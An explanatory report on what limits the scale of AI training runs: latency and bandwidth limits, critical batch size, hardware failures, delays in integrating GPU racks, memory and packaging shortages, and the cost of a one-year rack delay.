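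These minimum sizes limit how many servers can work efficiently. Suppose a model has 12 trillion parameters and 100 layers, and each step uses 4 million tokens. Each matrix then contains 89 blocks. Keeping a 100-stage pipeline full takes about 200 micro-batches, so the batch is large enough for only 34 copies of the model. That gives

89 blocks × 100 layers × 34 copies ≈ 300,000 servers

or 2.4 million GPUs. At full speed, they would do about 2×10^28 FLOP in three months, which is just enough to train this model. A model with twice as many parameters would need four times the compute, but could keep only twice as many servers busy. To finish a larger run on time, engineers would have to give each server less work than it needs to run efficiently.

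More GPUs still help beyond this point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation then falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. If it falls with the fourth root, 16 times as many GPUs do eight times as much work.

### The latency wall

A company can add bandwidth by buying more GPUs and links, but that doesn't shorten delays. On an A100, even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow about as much again for exchanging the result, which makes 9 microseconds per multiplication and 18 per layer. Each step goes through all the layers forward and then backward, so

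duration ≥ (tokens ÷ batch size) × 2 × layers × delay per layer

With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months have room for 2.2 billion such steps, which at 4 million tokens each come to 8.6×10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 430 trillion parameters and takes 2×10^31 FLOP to train. As a single formula, this is

largest run = 0.3 × (batch size × duration ÷ (2 × layers × delay per layer))² FLOP

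This is the latency wall, above which no number of GPUs could finish a run in three months under these assumptions. Even a run just below it would leave most of its GPUs idle. Keeping them busy requires a full pipeline, which makes each step three times as long and lowers the limit by a factor of nine, to about 3×10^30 FLOP.

Current training runs are far below the limit. In the first section's example of a 90-day run on 100 trillion tokens, the same delays would add up to 25 hours. Meta's steps of about 20 seconds are more than 5,000 times as long as the minimum. The estimate is rough because the limit depends on the square of every quantity in the formula, so if the true delay were three times as long, the limit would be one-ninth as high.

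### What faster links would gain

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a fuller simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide each run. It puts the efficient limit at the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Sparse models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers on InfiniBand | 2×10^28 | 7×10^28 |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1×10^29 | 7×10^28 |
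| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4×10^29 | 7×10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5×10^31 | 1×10^32 |

For dense models, the limit was slightly higher on the older A100 (3×10^28 FLOP) than on the H100, because arithmetic had sped up more than the links between servers.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better links would increase the scale of efficient training by at most two orders of magnitude. In their simulation, the increase exceeds three orders of magnitude when bandwidth and latency both improve, though they call those conditions perhaps unrealistically optimistic. Cutting latency to a tenth of its current level would bring it to only a few times the delay of reading from a GPU's own memory.

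### Failures and uneven work

The model assumes that GPUs never fail. At the Llama 3 run's failure rate, a run on 2.4 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 76 seconds. An ordinary synchronous job that takes ten minutes to restart would make almost no progress. Meta's method of restarting only one copy of the AI model would not be enough either, because it stalls the other copies for about three minutes. Even without these stalls, ten-minute repairs would keep about a fifth of the 34 copies offline at any time.

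Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider failures at this scale difficult but probably manageable. They may be right, but managing these failures would require much faster recovery than any company has demonstrated on 100,000 GPUs. Without it, failures would limit the size of a training run well before data movement did.

The model also assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens and that no GPU is slower than the rest, but these assumptions matter less. Stragglers wasted about 10% of GPU-hours in ByteDance's jobs, with no clear link to job size. Such a loss lowers utilisation in small and large runs alike, so it hardly changes the size at which utilisation starts to fall.

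### How large a batch can be

The most uncertain number in the model is the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so each step can make more progress, but the benefit eventually levels off. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite an approximation from 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times larger raises this to 91% of the maximum, so ten times the data per step yields only 1.8 times the progress.

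The critical batch size grows as models improve, because it takes more examples to detect their remaining errors. In their main simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, which gives an efficient limit of 2×10^28 FLOP for H100s. The limit rises to 3×10^33 FLOP if they instead assume growth with roughly the cube root, as DeepSeek reported. But DeepSeek looked for the batch size that gave the best results, which *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) treats as a different quantity from the critical batch size.

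Later measurements mostly fall between the two assumptions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula by Zhang and colleagues:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

*Power Lines* (2025) notes that this formula comes from a model of only 302 million parameters, but its own experiments also show the critical batch size growing as a power of the number of tokens. Model size seems to matter much less. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites research that attributes most of the growth to the increase in data.

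For 10.4 billion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no harm from batches of 2 million tokens with that much data, so the formula's estimate may be a little low. For the 12-trillion-parameter model, trained on 250 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 130 million tokens, compared with the 4 million in the simple calculation.

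If tokens grow with the square root of compute, this formula makes the critical batch size grow with compute to the power 0.235. Using that exponent in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations, along with their estimate of how the number of layers grows, raises the efficient limit from about 2×10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP and the latency wall from 2×10^31 to about 2×10^33 FLOP.

This is a long extrapolation, since 250 trillion tokens is about 24,000 times as much data as the test's 10.4 billion. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) also provides some evidence against continued growth. It measured the critical batch size while OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters were training. In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, following a similar pattern. If it also levels off in much longer runs, extra data will not allow ever larger batches.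 In the same experiments, starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical batch size grew let the 1-billion-parameter model reach a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps.

### Layers, experts and time

A wider model with fewer layers needs fewer sequential operations. Halving the number of layers would raise the latency wall fourfold, if the model still learned as well. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on this trade-off, so they estimated the usual number of layers from published models. Their rule gives about 137 layers for a model with 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek R1, which is that size, has only about 60. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model and the rule comes from dense ones, but the difference suggests that models can gain parameters without becoming much deeper.

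Mixture-of-experts models also do less arithmetic per parameter. If each token uses one in 64 of the experts, the latency wall falls 64-fold at the same batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, without measurements to support it, that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the sparsity factor. Here it would grow eightfold, which would exactly cancel the loss because the latency wall rises with the square of the batch size.

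Developers often train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper to run. The latency wall limits the number of training tokens, so at 200 tokens per parameter the largest model would have a tenth as many parameters as at 20, and training it would take a tenth of the compute, or 2×10^30 FLOP. If training on more data makes larger batches possible, they could offset part of this reduction.

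A longer run has room for more steps, so training for six months instead of three would raise the limit fourfold. Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil worked. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a company eventually does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

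### Racks of 72 GPUs

The calculation for H100s used scale-up domains of eight GPUs. A Vera Rubin rack joins 72 faster GPUs and performs 16-bit arithmetic 36 times as fast as an H100 server. Putting its specifications into the same formulas gives a minimum block about 30,000 numbers wide and a minimum group of about 420 tokens, both close to the values for the H100 server. About as many racks as H100 servers can therefore share a model efficiently, but each rack is 36 times as fast.

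Because a faster unit also allows a larger model, the bandwidth limit rises with the square of the speed, to about 3×10^31 FLOP. Latency then becomes the tighter constraint, limiting efficient training to about 3×10^30 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reached the same conclusion for H100 SuperPODs, in which fast links join 32 servers. However, their fuller simulation reached only 4×10^29 FLOP for dense models, even with NVLink speed between all H100s, so the efficient limit for Vera Rubin racks may also be well below 3×10^30 FLOP.

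Either figure is at least 20 times the limit for H100 servers, and money and power would probably limit a run before it reached either one. Doing 10^30 FLOP in three months would take about 450,000 Vera Rubin racks running at their peak rate and drawing about 85 GW. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that renting enough H100s for a run of that size would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

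### What has happened since 2024

In November 2024, the largest training run used about 10^26 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the largest run would grow by a factor of 4.2 each year, reaching 10^28 FLOP in about three years and the latency wall in about seven. At that rate, it would have reached about 2×10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

The largest known run is a quarter of that size. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train. Developers keep most training figures secret, so a larger run may exist. In November, Epoch AI (2026) still put long-term growth at fivefold a year. If the largest run were still Grok 4's size in December 2026 and grew at that rate from then on, it would reach 10^28 FLOP in late 2028, about a year later than predicted.

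Some of the best recent models used much less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The Chinese technology news site ITHome (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said some of the models used considerably less and public estimates had generally been too high.

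Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's biggest models probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that the company's next large run, delayed until January 2027, would use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the efficient limit for H100 servers.

Hardware for a larger run already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% MFU and without failures, it could do about 2×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, four times as much as Grok 4's training used. So far, the size of known runs seems to depend more on how companies choose to use their machines than on how many GPUs can work together. No one has yet tested the prediction about 10^28 FLOP.

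### Work outside the limit

Companies also use much of their compute for work that they can split into separate jobs. Before a long training run, they try many smaller ones to find out which methods work. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, said that such experiments are essential before a company commits to an expensive run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and expected one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Separate training runs and inference jobs don't have to exchange data with one another, so a company can do twice as many with twice the hardware.

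The limit applies only partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the ones that succeed. Different accelerators can work on different attempts without communicating. This kind of training can make a model much more capable. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

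However, the model writes each attempt one token at a time. At 7.3 milliseconds per token, the time a Rubin GPU needs to read a 70-billion-parameter model from memory, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 12 minutes. If every update had to wait for new attempts of that length, a three-month run would have time for fewer than 11,000 updates. More accelerators would allow more attempts per update, but they wouldn't make each attempt faster. Engineers can start new attempts before the latest update is ready, but the model then learns from attempts made by an older version of itself.

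Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo ease the limits on bandwidth and batch size, but each copy of the model still has to compute its layers and training steps in order.

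## How long new systems take to work, and what the delays cost

A new system may be in place for months before its first training run. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 rack costs a large cloud company about $3.9 million, including networking and storage. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs about 1,400 of these racks, or $5.4 billion of equipment. If the hardware lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $90 million.

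### From finished chip to working cluster

Factory workers mount the finished packages on boards, build the boards into trays and slide the trays into a rack. They test the rack for leaks and bad connections, then run it under heavy load (burn-in). At the data centre, technicians connect power, coolant and network cables and repeat many of the tests.

The customer can then do an acceptance run, training a standard model and comparing the speed with a reference figure. NVIDIA supplies scripts for this and reference results from its own H100 cluster. These runs can reveal weaknesses that tests of individual parts miss. On one older type of H100 server at Google Cloud, MFU was about 10% below the market average for a dense model of around 70 billion parameters, and 15 to 20% below it for a mixture-of-experts model.

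Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes. Kerravala (2026) writes in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell racks such as the GB200 had needed. NVIDIA had redesigned the trays for faster assembly, and its customers had experience with a similar rack.

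A system that is "in production" can be far from ready for a large training run. GB200 backplanes were still unreliable in August 2025, many months after the first deliveries.

A large site also fills up gradually, because factories and construction crews can't deliver everything at once. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of large sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that together would match a site's peak arithmetic rate.

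| Site | Nothing running | First computing power | Later computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Abilene site | 28 June 2025 | 130,000 on 26 September 2025 | 510,000 on 23 May 2026 |
| Meta's Prometheus | 20 September 2025 | 92,000 on 14 October 2025 | 760,000 on 28 May 2026 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 8 September 2025 | 280,000 on 19 October 2025 | 560,000 on 6 April 2026 |

Abilene took eight months to grow from its first 130,000 H100 equivalents to 510,000. These estimates rely on satellite images and permits, so they show roughly when capacity became available but not when it could run a long job reliably.

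### How software improved after launch

Even once a cluster is working, it runs below its eventual speed while engineers adapt the software to the new chip. Patel and Nishball compared versions of NVIDIA's training software from January to December 2024, using a 175-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s. On the same hardware, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) rose from 34% to 54% in 16-bit arithmetic and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit. The gains came partly from faster matrix multiplication routines and from collective operations that occupied fewer of the GPU's multiprocessors.

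The software's age affected utilization much more than the cluster's size did, at least up to about 2,000 GPUs. When the cluster for a 70-billion-parameter model grew from 64 to 2,048 H100s, 16-bit MFU fell only from 54.5% to 53.7%. All these results come from NVIDIA's own cluster, so customers may have done worse. Some of the software gains would also have helped a single server, so only part of the early shortfall was an integration loss.

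Most of the improvement in the H100's performance came in its first two years. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, performance rose only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, 23 months after large-scale deployment began.

Early software can cancel the advantage of a new chip. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. Its 16-bit peak is about 2.5 times as high. To match the value of an H100 at 54% MFU, a GB200 therefore needs an MFU of at least

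54% × 1.6 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 35%

If faults keep it out of use a tenth of the time, it needs 38%. The H100 itself was at 34% in January 2024, which Patel and Nishball estimate was about a year into its large-scale use.

### The record for Blackwell and Vera Rubin

| Milestone | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2024 | March 2025 |
| First quarter of sales | November 2024 to January 2025 | August to October 2026 |
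| Revenue in that quarter | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| Evidence of volume | About 50,000 GPUs at Abilene by September 2025 | Racks running at five cloud companies by November 2026 |
| Frontier model trained | GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026 | None announced by early December 2026 |

Blackwell took a little over a year to go from first sales to a trained model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had trained on GB200 racks, about six months after Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet completed a large run on them. Another developer may have finished a model earlier without disclosing the hardware. The time from announcement to sale is a poor measure of integration delays, because NVIDIA chooses how early to announce a product.

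Vera Rubin has started faster than Blackwell. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the $20 billion figure, which is nearly a fifth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for the quarter. Blackwell's $11 billion also included eight-GPU servers, which are easier to install. But revenue measures deliveries rather than working clusters. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as companies with running racks, and notes that NVIDIA gave no shipment count.

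### Integration delays and shortages

The causes of the delays differ, and some had more than one.

| Delay | Reported length | Integration problems | Shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPU, 2024 | Several months | Low yield, which led to a redesign of the die | Factory capacity for the new interposers |
| GB200 racks, 2024–25 | No single figure | Heat, leaks, backplane faults and immature software | None identified as the main cause |
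| Kyber, reported in July 2026 | More than 12 months | A midplane that is hard to manufacture | None reported |
| Some Rubin racks, late 2026 | From late 2026 to early 2027 | Cooling of denser systems | HBM4, packaging capacity and other parts |

The latest delay was forecast by the investment bank Nomura, which cut its 2026 estimate for Nvidia's Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*. Nomura lowered its 2026 forecast for NVL72 racks much less, from 62,000 to 60,000, and raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, so the two-year rack total increased.

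Sixty thousand racks hold 4.3 million GPUs, so most of the racks must contain Blackwell chips. The cut in Rubin chips is enough to fill about 5,400 racks, but the forecast for all racks fell by only 2,000. Older racks may be filling part of this gap of about 3,400 racks. Some of the missing Rubin chips would have gone into racks in 2027 anyway, so the substitution may be smaller than the gap implies.

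The Chinese news site DoNews attributes the delay to the change of product generation and to shortages of memory and other parts. 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, argues that the delay doesn't indicate a major problem with the Rubin platform. The article adds that a shortage of any one part can hold up a whole rack. Tightly integrated systems are more exposed to this than separate servers, so integration can make an ordinary shortage more costly.

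### Whether integration sets the pace

Some analysts see the repeated delays as a sign that integration now limits how fast AI computing can advance. SemiAnalysis reported both the unreliable GB200 racks and the Kyber delay. Blackwood writes that a large installation creates value only when its operators can keep the whole system working efficiently, so packaging and links matter as much as the chips' arithmetic. Tu also saw the Kyber delay as a sign of how hard it still is to scale up the next generation.

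Tu's supply-chain sources in Taiwan, by contrast, expected little effect on NVIDIA's chip plans or on server supply. NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in the company's quarterly results in November that "our roadmap is on track". The company still plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028. Kress's statement is compatible with a delay to the Kyber rack, because a plan for the chip doesn't determine which rack will hold it.

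SemiAnalysis itself offers some support for the more optimistic view. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that the GB200 was ramping up only slightly more slowly than earlier generations had, and that they expected much better software by the end of the year.

The growth of the largest sites is stronger evidence against integration as the main limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth per year. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If companies were struggling to put chips together, the largest sites would probably have grown more slowly than the supply of chips.

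This comparison is limited because Epoch AI counts a data centre's peak arithmetic speed, and a data centre can run many separate jobs. A site could therefore double in size without making its largest training run twice as fast. No known run has yet used most of such a site's capacity for months at a time.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, by a measure that includes memory and links between chips. Capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links therefore seem to have increased the useful output of each unit of arithmetic, at least for inference.

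A problem with one rack design also affects only part of the supply. Google's TPUs use a different design, and the computing power shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. Much of the world's computing power is also outside the giant data centres. When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centres, the 13 American sites in it held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had delivered.

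### Packaging, memory, electricity and money

Nomura's forecast suggests that packaging and memory were the tighter limits on Rubin in late 2026. Buyers wanted more racks than suppliers could deliver, which the bank attributed partly to weak HBM4 yields and limited packaging capacity at TSMC. Adding factory capacity would ease the packaging shortage. The weak yields are partly a manufacturing problem inside the memory stack, so the boundary between supply and integration is not always clear.

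Electricity and buildings have longer lead times than rack installation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, while the cloud companies needed a month or two to bring new racks into production. These periods can't simply be added together, because a company can build the site while it waits for the racks, but faster integration won't help if the building is late.

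Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 nevertheless has the most computing power of any site. SpaceX plans to increase its total capacity from about 3 GW at the end of 2026 to more than 13 GW a year later, according to EconoTimes. DoNews notes that orders on this scale still depend on construction, electricity and finance.

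Finance may become the hardest of these limits to relax. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue grew by 110% over the past year, and if total spending on AI grew at that rate for two more years, it would exceed $4 trillion a year. Better integration could help by getting more useful work from each dollar of hardware.

### What a one-year slip costs

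The cost of a late rack depends on what buyers install instead. As a share of the world's useful AI computing at the end of the year,

loss = a × f × (1 − r)

where a is the share of computing installed during that year, f is the part of those additions that would have come from the new rack, and r is the useful output of the replacement compared with the new rack.

If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of it is new at the end, so a = 0.6. For f, 0.4 is a reasonable guess, since Rubin chips make up about 38% of the GPUs in Nomura's forecast for 2026. For r, the estimate uses 0.5. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026), an article from a Russian trade site, says Kyber was to have four times the performance of a Blackwell NVL72. It has twice as many GPU packages, so each would do twice as much. An r of 0.5 therefore means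 that buyers install the same number of Blackwell packages instead. The loss is

0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 12%

At 2.5-fold annual growth, the total would make up 12% in about seven weeks.

| What buyers install instead | r | Computing lost | Equivalent delay in total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 24% | 16 weeks |
| Blackwell racks | 0.5 | 12% | 7 weeks |
| The new chips in the current rack | 0.9 | 2.4% | 10 days |

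The last row is closest to the probable effect of a Kyber delay, because NVIDIA could still sell Rubin Ultra in racks of 72. The 0.9 in that row is a guess. A model like DeepSeek R1, whose experts ran best on at most 32 GPUs, might lose nothing, while a model designed for 144 GPUs could lose much more than 10%.

A developer that had planned to buy only the new rack (f = 1) would lose more than the average. If it bought Blackwell racks instead, it would have 30% less computing capacity at the end of the year, which is about 20 weeks of growth at the same rate.

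The estimate assumes that the new rack would have worked well from the start. If its software began as far behind as the H100's was in January 2024, when the H100 ran at about 63% of the speed it reached a year later, the 12% loss would shrink by more than half. But engineers would also start tuning the software a year late, so some of the loss would carry over into the following year.
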